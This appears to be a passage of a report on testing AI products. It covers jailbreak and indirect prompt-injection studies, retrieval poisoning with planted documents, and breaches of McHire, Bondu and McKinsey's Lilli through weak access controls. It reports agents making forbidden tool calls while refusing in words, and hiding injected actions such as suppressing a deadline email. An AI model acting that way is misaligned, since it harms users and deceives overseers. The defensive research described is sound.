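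Allowing different numbers of attempts can even reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request, with up to 25 tries, beat the nested-fiction attack, which had one try, by 64 per cent to 32 per cent. After Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five tries and changed how the rewriting search worked, the fiction attack led by 66 per cent to 16 per cent. A vendor who compares two products using different numbers of attempts could produce a similar reversal without noticing.

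The system prompt can also affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, even when the prompt has nothing to do with safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks against seven small open models in their default state. They then replayed the same attacks after adding a system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 rose from 2 per cent to as much as 58 per cent. For another pairing of model and attack, it fell from 54 per cent to as little as 2 per cent.

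These are extreme cases, but at least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. The conscientious personality raised the ASR of one attack on Llama 2 by 56 percentage points and of another by only 4, and left a third unchanged. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share with each other, which changed an ASR of 14 per cent by between −10 and +50 points. The insurer's assistant has its own system prompt, so a result for the bare model may be too high or too low for the product.

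Some products use filters that inspect messages before or after the model processes them. Testing the model without its filters may make the product look less secure than it is. A client who tests the product with its filters will need to test again if the filters change.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its stated limits

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to control many of these factors. In its benchmark, testers send a model each harmful request unchanged, then versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The resilience gap is the difference between the two rates of safe replies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight open models with 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage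 points.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than before. Maple and colleagues say this may reflect real robustness, errors by the judge, or a failure to understand the disguised requests. A model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with measures of capability, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". For example, the insurer's assistant could get a very low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing to discuss claims.

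The benchmark covers single text prompts from an attacker who can only send a message and read the reply. Maple and colleagues state that it does not cover longer conversations, images, agents and other systems that use tools, extraction of system prompts, data poisoning, or attacks on the surrounding infrastructure. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark of models, and stating them makes the results more useful. However, the benchmark does not cover most of what the insurer needs to know about its assistant's access to claims and email.

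Maple and colleagues also warn against comparing attack success rates from different benchmarks. HarmBench uses specialised classifiers, JailbreakBench uses a language model to judge whether a reply is safe, and the two define harmful behaviour differently. When a benchmark's prompts are public, developers can also train models on them and raise the scores without making the models more robust. Maple and colleagues argue that anyone publishing a benchmark to support purchasing decisions must explain why it includes or excludes each attack and type of harm, and what remains uncovered. A vendor could meet the same standard by including a page on scope in its report.

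### What 500 failed attempts can show

A report with no successful jailbreaks may seem to avoid these problems, but it still leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose that a tester makes 500 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the probability that all 500 fail is (1 − *p*)^500. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

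(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

If every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 500 attempts, the bound is 0.6 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a tester would see 500 failures in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that.

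An attacker may try more than once, and at a success rate of 0.6 per cent, 200 attempts have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.994^200). A tester would need about 11,700 failed attempts in a row to bring the upper bound on the success rate low enough to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Holistic AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score for resisting jailbreaks, based on 37 prompts. Even if those were independent attempts, the upper bound would be about 8 per cent.

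The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every attempt has the same probability of success, and one result does not affect another. Five hundred prompts made from 25 templates may behave more like 25 attempts if a template tends to work or fail whatever the topic. The upper bound would then be about 11 per cent.
- The tester's attempts resemble the attacker's. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and may have a technique that the tester doesn't know.
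- The judge catches every success. If it misses half of them at random, the upper bound doubles to 1.2 per cent.
- The model, system prompt and filters stay the same after the test.

Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by type of harm, partly because they could not give proper margins of error. Their testers had made many attacks from only 24 requests per type of harm, and any margin would have left out the judge's mistakes.

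The figure of 0.6 per cent also applies only to the endpoint that the tester attacked. If all 500 attempts went through the chat window, the tester made none through uploaded documents, the claims database or the email tool, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 100 per cent for each of those. More chat prompts would narrow only the estimate for the chat window.

Small success rates also matter more when an attacker can reach many people. An injected instruction that works 1 per cent of the time would fall short of OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold for a bounty. But if an attacker emailed it to 10,000 users of an email assistant, it would work on about 100 of them. Brown and Jaycox describe how hard such flaws are to confirm, since Google's staff may not be able to tell whether a reported flaw is false or just appears about once in every hundred tries.

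### Where jailbreak tests are useful

Jailbreak tests suit products whose main danger is harmful text, such as a companion chatbot for teenagers that might encourage self-harm. They can find problems there that ordinary safety tests miss. Maple and colleagues found that some types of harm, including child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, rarely appeared in response to plain requests but appeared more often under attack.

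Developers of the most capable models have an even stronger reason to test for jailbreaks. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its safeguards are a security boundary. The user is the attacker, the protected asset is dangerous knowledge, and a breach could cause mass casualties. Such a jailbreak has all the elements of a security failure, even though it happens in the attacker's own session.

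This helps explain why companies that exclude jailbreaks from one bounty pay for them in another. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of prompts) if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Reports of ordinary technical vulnerabilities go to a different programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in its private programme on biological risks to $50,000.

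*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that one jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls on Anthropic's models, and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99 per cent of cases. If as much as 1 per cent still got through, a persistent attacker would have a good chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Developers therefore also need to notice repeated attempts and stop the people making them. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring among the aims of its safety bounty.

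Jailbreak tests are also useful as regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The insurer could run the same prompts, with the same judge and number of attempts, before and after it edits the system prompt or switches models. Keeping these conditions fixed reduces many of the problems with comparing ASRs. Park and colleagues' results suggest that such tests are worth running even after an edit that seems unrelated to safety. The insurer should repeat both runs, since a small difference may come from the model's randomness.

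Finally, a jailbreak may be one step in a larger attack. Suppose the insurer's assistant normally refuses to look up other people's claims, but a customer gets around the refusal. The database accepts the assistant's request because the tool uses a shared account, and the email tool then sends the file to an address the customer chose. The jailbreak matters because two other controls also failed. Anthropic asks researchers in its security bounty to submit one vulnerability per report, unless they have to combine several to demonstrate their impact. A tester who traces the whole attack can tell the insurer to restrict the shared account and the email recipients, which would protect the claim files even if the next jailbreak works.

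## Experiments on refusals, tool use and retrieved content

The vendor argued to the insurer that a model that resists manipulation protects everything behind it. This assumes that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation will also refuse to carry it out. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving models the same requests with and without tools. Others have measured how often agents follow instructions hidden in outside content, and how often planted documents change a model's answers.

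### Refusals in chat and actions through tools

Some early results concern browser agents, in which a model operates a web browser. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on BrowserART, a 2024 set of 100 harmful behaviours. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12 per cent of the requests as a chatbot, but the browser agent built on it complied with 74 per cent without any jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found that the agent pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours after people reworded the requests. These models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

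For a closer comparison, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026, *Behavior Beyond Text*) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request came in three versions. In the first, the model could only chat. The second gave it tools for tasks such as placing a trade, retrieving a patient's record or changing a grade. The third kept the tools and added the kind of pressure found in jailbreaks. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each received 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

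Twenty fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe. For example, a rule might flag a call that asked for protected health data or one that left out a required approval. The main measure covers only requests that the model refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

A model that rarely refuses therefore can't raise or lower its score just by refusing less.

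| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence with tools, ordinary prompt | Divergence with tools, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When given tools, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289 with an ordinary prompt and about 190 under pressure. Llama refused at almost the same rate in chat but was less than half as likely to make unsafe calls for requests it had refused, so a buyer comparing only chat refusals would have missed this difference.

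The published rates imply that both models were less likely to make unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat, though the difference was small for Qwen. Qwen made unsafe calls for about 52 per cent of the requests it had refused and 62 per cent of those it had not. For Llama, the corresponding figures are 23 and 48 per cent.

Command-R's low score overstates its safety. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40 per cent of benign requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. A company that wanted a useful assistant would probably have it use tools more often. A system prompt with safety reminders reduced divergence in all five models, from 25 to 3 per cent in Gemma but only from 63 to 39 per cent in Qwen.

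Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording, because the prompts for the versions with tools mentioned those tools explicitly. The test ended when the model produced a tool call, and no software carried it out. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, decided which chat replies were refusals. It agreed with Claude Fable 5 on 97.4 per cent of a sample, but both models come from Anthropic and might make the same mistakes.

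Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, using a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had associated with refusing. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat eliminated only 13 to 34 per cent of unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90 per cent in Gemma, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. The weakened pattern therefore explains only part of the problem, and strengthening it tends to make a model less active without making its actions safer.

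#### Refusing and acting in the same conversation

A model can also refuse in words and carry out the request in the same conversation. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models for this, all among the most capable in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models tools that returned invented personal data in six simulated settings, such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. They varied the scenario, the wording and the system prompt, and obtained 17,420 usable results for about $120 in fees.

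With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80 per cent of the jailbreak runs, while the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. Claude used no tools in 74 per cent of runs, which accounts for most of its advantage. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 31 to 73 per cent. But in 219 runs, a model still made a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. This was much more common in GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use. Of the 266 runs in which it refused, it had made a forbidden call in 211, or 79.3 per cent. For Claude, the figure was 7.2 per cent.

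Some of these cases are less serious than others. The model may have looked up a patient's record and then declined to share it because it was private. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a violation, because in a real system the query would already have reached the data. At the insurer, the seriousness would depend on what the tool does. If the assistant looks up a stranger's claim and then refuses to describe it, the customer learns nothing, but refusing after emailing the claim does not undo the disclosure.

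The experiment also included software that checked each call against fixed rules and, in one condition, blocked forbidden ones. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, blocking reduced how often personal data appeared in the replies by 6 to 31 percentage points. Cartagena has an interest in this result because the blocking software comes from his open-source project, but the result is consistent with advice from NIST and David C to put safeguards outside the model.

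In one of the blocked runs, Claude recognised a jailbreak attempt and said it should not comply. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The insurer's vendor, by contrast, relies on the model to protect the data.

#### Weaker refusals in text

Tools can also make a model's written refusals less reliable. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept both images and text. The requests, taken from three public datasets, paired a picture with a harmful question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The tools could only inspect the picture, for example by enlarging part of it or reading its text.

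All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them, on all three datasets. The average failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 17.7 per cent. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest relative increase, 68.7 per cent, on one dataset, where its failure rate rose from 24.9 to 42.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's average failure rate rose only from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent.

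Takehi and colleagues suspected that the tools' output made the model lose track of the original request and its harmful purpose. Failures did become more common as the number of tool calls grew. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 per cent on average. The information that the tools returned seems to matter less. The failure rate was 34.2 per cent with a fake zoom tool that returned the picture unchanged, and 34.0 per cent with a working one.

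This study covers only harmful answers, since its tools inspect pictures and cannot send emails or change records. It is still relevant to jailbreak-only reports, because a vendor who tests the model alone may underestimate how often the finished product will produce harmful text.

#### Evidence that refusal training partly carries over

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat can also make it somewhat less likely to act on them. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests and a tool that fetched a web page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 per cent of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. But after being trained to refuse the same requests in plain text, some models made fewer of these calls and still used the tool for benign requests.

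The study also shows why a tester needs to check what a model writes as well as its tool calls. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge instead, and its responses were harmful for 67.2 per cent of requests overall.

### Why a judge of text misses unsafe actions

Once an agent can act, the tester has to decide whether to count attempts or completed actions. *SafeArena* (2025) gave web agents 250 harmful tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o attempted 68.7 per cent of them, including the 34.7 per cent it completed. The attempt rate reflects the agent's willingness, while the completion rate also depends on its competence, so a more capable model with the same willingness would do more harm.

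*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks in an isolated environment with a working browser, file system, command line and messaging tool. The agents also used local copies of workplace websites, so they could do real damage to files and settings without affecting anyone outside. Some tasks involved a malicious user. In others, the user meant no harm but a simulated colleague or customer tried to manipulate the agent.

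Vijayvargiya and colleagues judged each run in two ways. A script checked the final state of the environment, for instance whether the agent had deleted a protected file or posted confidential data. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Among runs in which the agent got far enough to face the risk, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 49 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 4 and 73 per cent of those by o3-mini, with the other five models in between.

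These rates may be too low. When two human experts reviewed a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, they classed 71.7 per cent as unsafe, compared with 35.9 per cent for the AI judge. The judge tended to miss cases in which the agent called tools to fulfil the harmful request without ever agreeing to it in words. It also classed many runs as having failed to reach the risky step because of an error message, even though the agent had recovered and carried on.

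GPT-4.1 had access to the agent's actions and still missed about half of the unsafe runs. The judge in a typical jailbreak-only report has only the final reply. In one task, several models made a private code repository public at the request of a fired employee. A brief reply confirming the change would contain no forbidden text, and the harm would be visible only in the repository's settings.

Depending on the model, the judge rated a run safe in 6 to 15 per cent of cases where the script found actual damage. But scripts can't detect failed attempts. For o3-mini, they found unsafe outcomes in only 32 per cent of the relevant runs, less than half the judge's figure. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore recommend using both. For the insurer, this would mean reading the assistant's replies and tool calls, and checking the log of sent emails and the claims database.

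### A public competition in indirect prompt injection

In the experiments on refusals, the harmful request usually came from the user, whereas indirect injections arrive in content that the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

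The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox and had to get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then miss the deadline without knowing anything had gone wrong.

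In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored how well the agent's visible reply hid the injection and the action from the user. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the main results, and Opus in 13 of them. Attacks on agents with ordinary tools succeeded most often, at 4.8 per cent on average, compared with 3.1 per cent for computer use and 2.5 per cent for coding.

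The separate judges allow an estimate of how much a text-only test would miss. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and in about 53 per cent of those cases its reply also passed the prompt judge. Someone who read only the replies would have missed roughly half of its harmful actions. For Opus, which rarely carried out the action at all, the share missed would have been 24 per cent. The participants were trying to hide their attacks, so accidental failures might be easier to notice, but real attackers would also have reason to hide theirs.

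More capable models were not clearly safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

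The choice of attacks also affects the result of a test. The organisers later tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus. A vendor that built its library of injections by testing weak models could try all of them on a strong one, find nothing and give the client a misleadingly good result.

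The success rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover or guess both. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, which does not cover attackers who adapt over several turns. The denominator also includes every draft participants tried. Counting only the 67,634 attacks they submitted for judging would raise the overall rate from 3 to about 13 per cent.

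The competition's sponsors included developers of some of the models, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which protects against one kind of bias. Most models ran without extended reasoning, and their developers have since released newer models. In the later test, 16 per cent of the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the original ranking may be out of date.

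### Planted documents in retrieval systems

A planted document can also do harm by giving false information that the application retrieves and the model repeats, even if it contains no instructions for the model. At the insurer, a false statement about which repairs a policy covers could lead the assistant to give customers the wrong advice.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) drew attention to this kind of retrieval poisoning. It took questions from Natural Questions, a standard research dataset, and chose a false answer to each. For each question, it added five texts to a collection of 2,681,468, or about 0.0002 per cent of the collection, and the model gave the false answer 97 per cent of the time.

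So few texts can have this effect because the search component gives the model only the handful of texts in the collection that seem most relevant to the question. If the model receives five texts and an attacker has planted five that rank highly, all five may be the attacker's. The percentage of the collection that an attacker has altered is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) examined how researchers count successes in such experiments. They used 100 questions from each of two datasets and a system that gave the model the five highest-ranked passages. One dataset was HotpotQA, whose collection contains 5,233,329 passages according to *PIDP-Attack* (2026). Their main model, Llama-3-8B, is small and old.

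With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, 60 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's false answer, and with five passages, 96 did. These counts include any answers that mentioned the false statement only to reject it. When an AI judge counted only answers that endorsed the statement, the count for one planted passage fell from 60 to 35, with another 9 uncertain. The published figures also imply that at least 13 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's chosen words without any planted passages.

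Many researchers still count matching words. *GuardRAG* (2026), which tested a defence with six models including GPT-5, counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This method has a similar problem to the keyword checks that Nguyen and colleagues found unreliable for jailbreaks, and it can change how effective a defence appears. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the word count gave 60 successful attacks both with and without a defence called TrustRAG, but the AI judge's count of endorsements fell from 35 to 11 with TrustRAG.

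Dahal and Xiong tested another defence, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and endorsements of the false answers rose from 35 to 61. They also tested a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the search scores. It stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage per question, but none when there were five. A vendor who tested the detector with only one planted passage per question would have missed this failure.

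The size and content of the collection also affect the result. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covered 15 datasets, 10 of them expanded versions of existing ones. Most attacks worked well on the original datasets but much less well on the expanded ones. Some also had lower success rates than earlier papers had reported, probably because of differences in model settings. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that attacks generally became less effective as the collection grew, because planted documents faced more competition.

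Companies often have much smaller collections. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested a set of policy rules in which one planted rule made up 1.6 per cent of the total, implying about 60 rules. The search component retrieved the planted rule for about 85 per cent of prompts. This figure measures only retrieval, not how often the model followed the rule.

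| Experiment | Collection | Planted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 2,681,468 texts | 5 texts per question (0.0002%) | False answer given for 97% of questions |
| Dahal and Xiong | 5,233,329 passages | 1 passage per question (0.00002%) | False answer mentioned in 60 of 100 replies, endorsed in 35 |
| Dahal and Xiong | 5,233,329 passages | 5 passages per question (0.0001%) | False answer mentioned in 96 of 100 replies |
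| *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks* | About 60 rules | 1 rule (1.6%) | Planted rule retrieved for about 85% of prompts |

The insurer's policy wording might repeat the same terms in many documents, so a single false document would have to compete with the others. But a claim file might be the only source about a particular accident, so there might be nothing to contradict a false document in it. Having staff read every upload would help only partly. In *SilentRetrieval*, ten researchers rated a sample of documents and found 56.7 per cent of those made with the PoisonedRAG method suspicious, but only 14.7 per cent of those made with the newer method.

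### Simulated tools and real access checks

Most of these experiments left out the parts of a product that decide whether an action is allowed. The tools in *Mind the GAP* returned all their data to anyone who asked, with no login or limit on the number of requests. Gupta and colleagues did not run the tool calls. In the injection competition, a language model simulated some of the tools' output, and the organisers prepared the rest in advance. The agents in *OPENAGENTSAFETY* used working software, but on copies of websites that the researchers set up.

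Retrieval experiments usually make a similar assumption about who can write to the collection. *ShieldRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add documents and understands how the system works, and describes this as realistic for open or weakly governed sources. That assumption is reasonable for studying what happens after a document gets in, but at the insurer, upload permissions determine whether it can get in. If the assistant searches a customer's uploads only when she is signed in, a false document affects only her own session, but if all uploads go into one shared collection, it could affect everyone.

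A simulated test can therefore overstate the risk, because a real server might reject the request. It can also understate the risk. Cartagena and Teixeira judged each tool call separately, but they cite earlier work in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences more than 90 per cent of the time. A real product may also give its tools broader permissions than its developers realise, or hold data that the researchers did not simulate.

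The 52 per cent figure for Qwen measures the model's choices under particular conditions. A product built on Qwen could leak data at a different rate, because leakage also depends on whose permissions the tools use.

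## Breaches of AI products that needed no jailbreak

Between January 2025 and February 2026, security researchers reached private data in four AI products through missing logins, a guessable password and faulty access checks, without having to manipulate a model. The insurer's vendor relies on the model to protect everything behind it, but the model cannot block requests that bypass it.

### McHire

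About 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire, a website built by Paradox.ai where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours on the site in June 2025, after seeing complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. Their report, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025), describes how they applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the bot. The injection failed because Olivia seemed to be limited to a fixed list of replies.

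If they had stopped there and written a jailbreak-only report, Olivia would have received a nearly perfect score. The score would have been accurate, but a bot with a fixed list of replies resists jailbreaks mainly because its output is so limited.

They then went to the sign-in page for restaurant owners, which had a separate link for Paradox.ai's own staff. Entering 123456 as both username and password made them administrators of a test restaurant. This did little harm by itself, since the restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff, but they could now see how the employer's side of the application worked. They noticed that the application fetched each applicant's record by number, and changing the number brought up another applicant's details.

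The password was a failure of authentication, and the missing check on record numbers was a failure of authorisation, the same IDOR flaw that would let one of the insurer's customers read another's claim. Even with a better password, anyone who already had a McHire account, such as the manager of a single restaurant, could have exploited the IDOR. The records contained names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and whatever the applicant had entered. They also contained a token that would let its holder sign in as the applicant.

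Carroll and Curry say they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million applicants. That figure probably comes from the number of their own test application, which was around 64,185,742. They retrieved seven records, five of which held personal information, according to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The company also says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. If so, the researchers could have reached the data of fewer than 32 million people.

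Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of receiving the report and confirmed the next evening that it had resolved both problems. It said that its records showed that nobody else had used the test account, that nobody had logged into it since 2019, and that Social Security numbers had remained protected.

Paradox.ai also said none of its penetration tests had found the issue. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the company had announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against the ISO 27001 and SOC 2 security standards. Paradox.ai replied that it had not held its contractors to its internal security standards at the time. KrebsOnSecurity also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers.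 Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

Conventional testing can also miss a forgotten account, because penetration testers work within a scope agreed with the client, and the client can easily leave that account out. Such accounts can also go unchecked when it is unclear which of two companies is responsible for them. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, says that customer and supplier should both check for default passwords, but that each often assumes the other will.

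### Bondu

Bondu sells a cuddly toy that uses AI models to talk to children between three and nine years old. The company's website says it developed the toy's safety and behaviour systems over 18 months of beta testing, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). Bondu also ran what was in effect a public jailbreak test. WIRED reported that the company offered $500 for an inappropriate reply from the toy and said nobody had managed to get one.

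In January 2026, a neighbour who had ordered two of the toys asked the security researcher Joseph Thacker whether they were safe. Thacker, in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, describes what happened next. Thacker's friend Joel Margolis took about half an hour to find a web page with a button for signing in with Google. Behind it was the company's own administration console, which any Google account could open. (Thacker's timeline misprints the year as 2025. A letter to Bondu from the US senator Maggie Hassan, Hassan (2026), gives the date as 10 January 2026.)

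The console held more than 50,000 transcripts of conversations with the toy. It also listed children's names and birth dates, family members' names, each child's likes and dislikes, and the goals parents had set. It showed each toy's approximate location and let visitors restart the toys or update their firmware. Separately, the researchers found an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) that returned a child's profile to anyone who guessed its identifier.

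Google verified each visitor's identity, but the console didn't check whether that person worked for Bondu. Thacker calls this flaw an authentication bypass, although authentication worked. A reviewer who checked only whether the console required a login would have missed the problem.

Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after Margolis sent the full report and fixed the flaws by the next day. Its engineers found several more access-control problems in their own review. The company told the researchers that its logs showed no unauthorised access apart from theirs. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) adds that Bondu relaunched the portal with authentication.

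The company's public assurances are harder to reconcile with what the researchers found. On its website, Bondu promised "secure authentication" and said that only authorised core team members who needed personal data could see that data. Thacker says the whole team shared customer support work, so all of them had access. Hassan asked Bondu what privacy and security testing it had done before selling the toy, and whether it had used AI tools to program the portal.

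Bondu had good reason to test the toy's replies, since a harmful answer to a small child is a serious failure. But attempts to win the $500 reward would not have uncovered the transcripts, which one of the researchers warned could help someone lure a child into danger.

### Lilli

Lilli is an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey, where staff use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. In February 2026, a startup called CodeWall attacked Lilli with an AI agent, and it published the results in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026). CodeWall sells automated attacks of this kind to companies that want to find their own weaknesses.

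According to CodeWall, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login. One of them had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker run text from a request as part of a database command. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database. It also used an IDOR to read individual employees' search histories. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing.

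CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that investigators, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no sign that the researcher or any other unauthorised outsider had accessed client data or confidential client information.

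Both accounts could be true. CodeWall emphasises what its agent could have read, while McKinsey describes what investigators found evidence of someone reading. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, criticises CodeWall for blurring the differences between data the agent could reach, data it opened and data it took away. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals, some of which may be database row counts that the agent inferred without retrieving the contents.

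McKinsey's statement also refers only to client data, so it would still be correct if the agent had read information about employees, as CodeWall says it did. The chat messages are harder to reconcile with the statement. If consultants used Lilli to discuss client engagements, as CodeWall says, even a small sample of messages would probably include something confidential. If McKinsey's investigators are right, the agent presumably counted most of the messages without opening them.

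The two sides also disagree about the files. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had reached only the file names, and that McKinsey stored the files elsewhere. CodeWall considers the names alone sensitive, which is plausible because McKinsey advises on mergers.

Price says that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended CodeWall's post before agreeing on a publication date. This would have given McKinsey a chance to object to the figures, but it does not confirm them. The evidence for the flaws is stronger than the evidence for the totals, since McKinsey acknowledged a vulnerability and CodeWall's description of the attack is technically plausible. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, Michael D'Angelo of Promptfoo, which sells AI testing, similarly says that the public record supports the general account of the attack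 but does not prove every count.

#### Writable system prompts

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says the SQL injection allowed writing as well as reading. An attacker could therefore have rewritten the instructions that determine how Lilli answers, which sources it cites and what it refuses. Consultants might then have passed on bad financial advice, trusting it because it came from their own firm's tool. CodeWall does not say its agent changed anything, and describes its testing as limited to verification.

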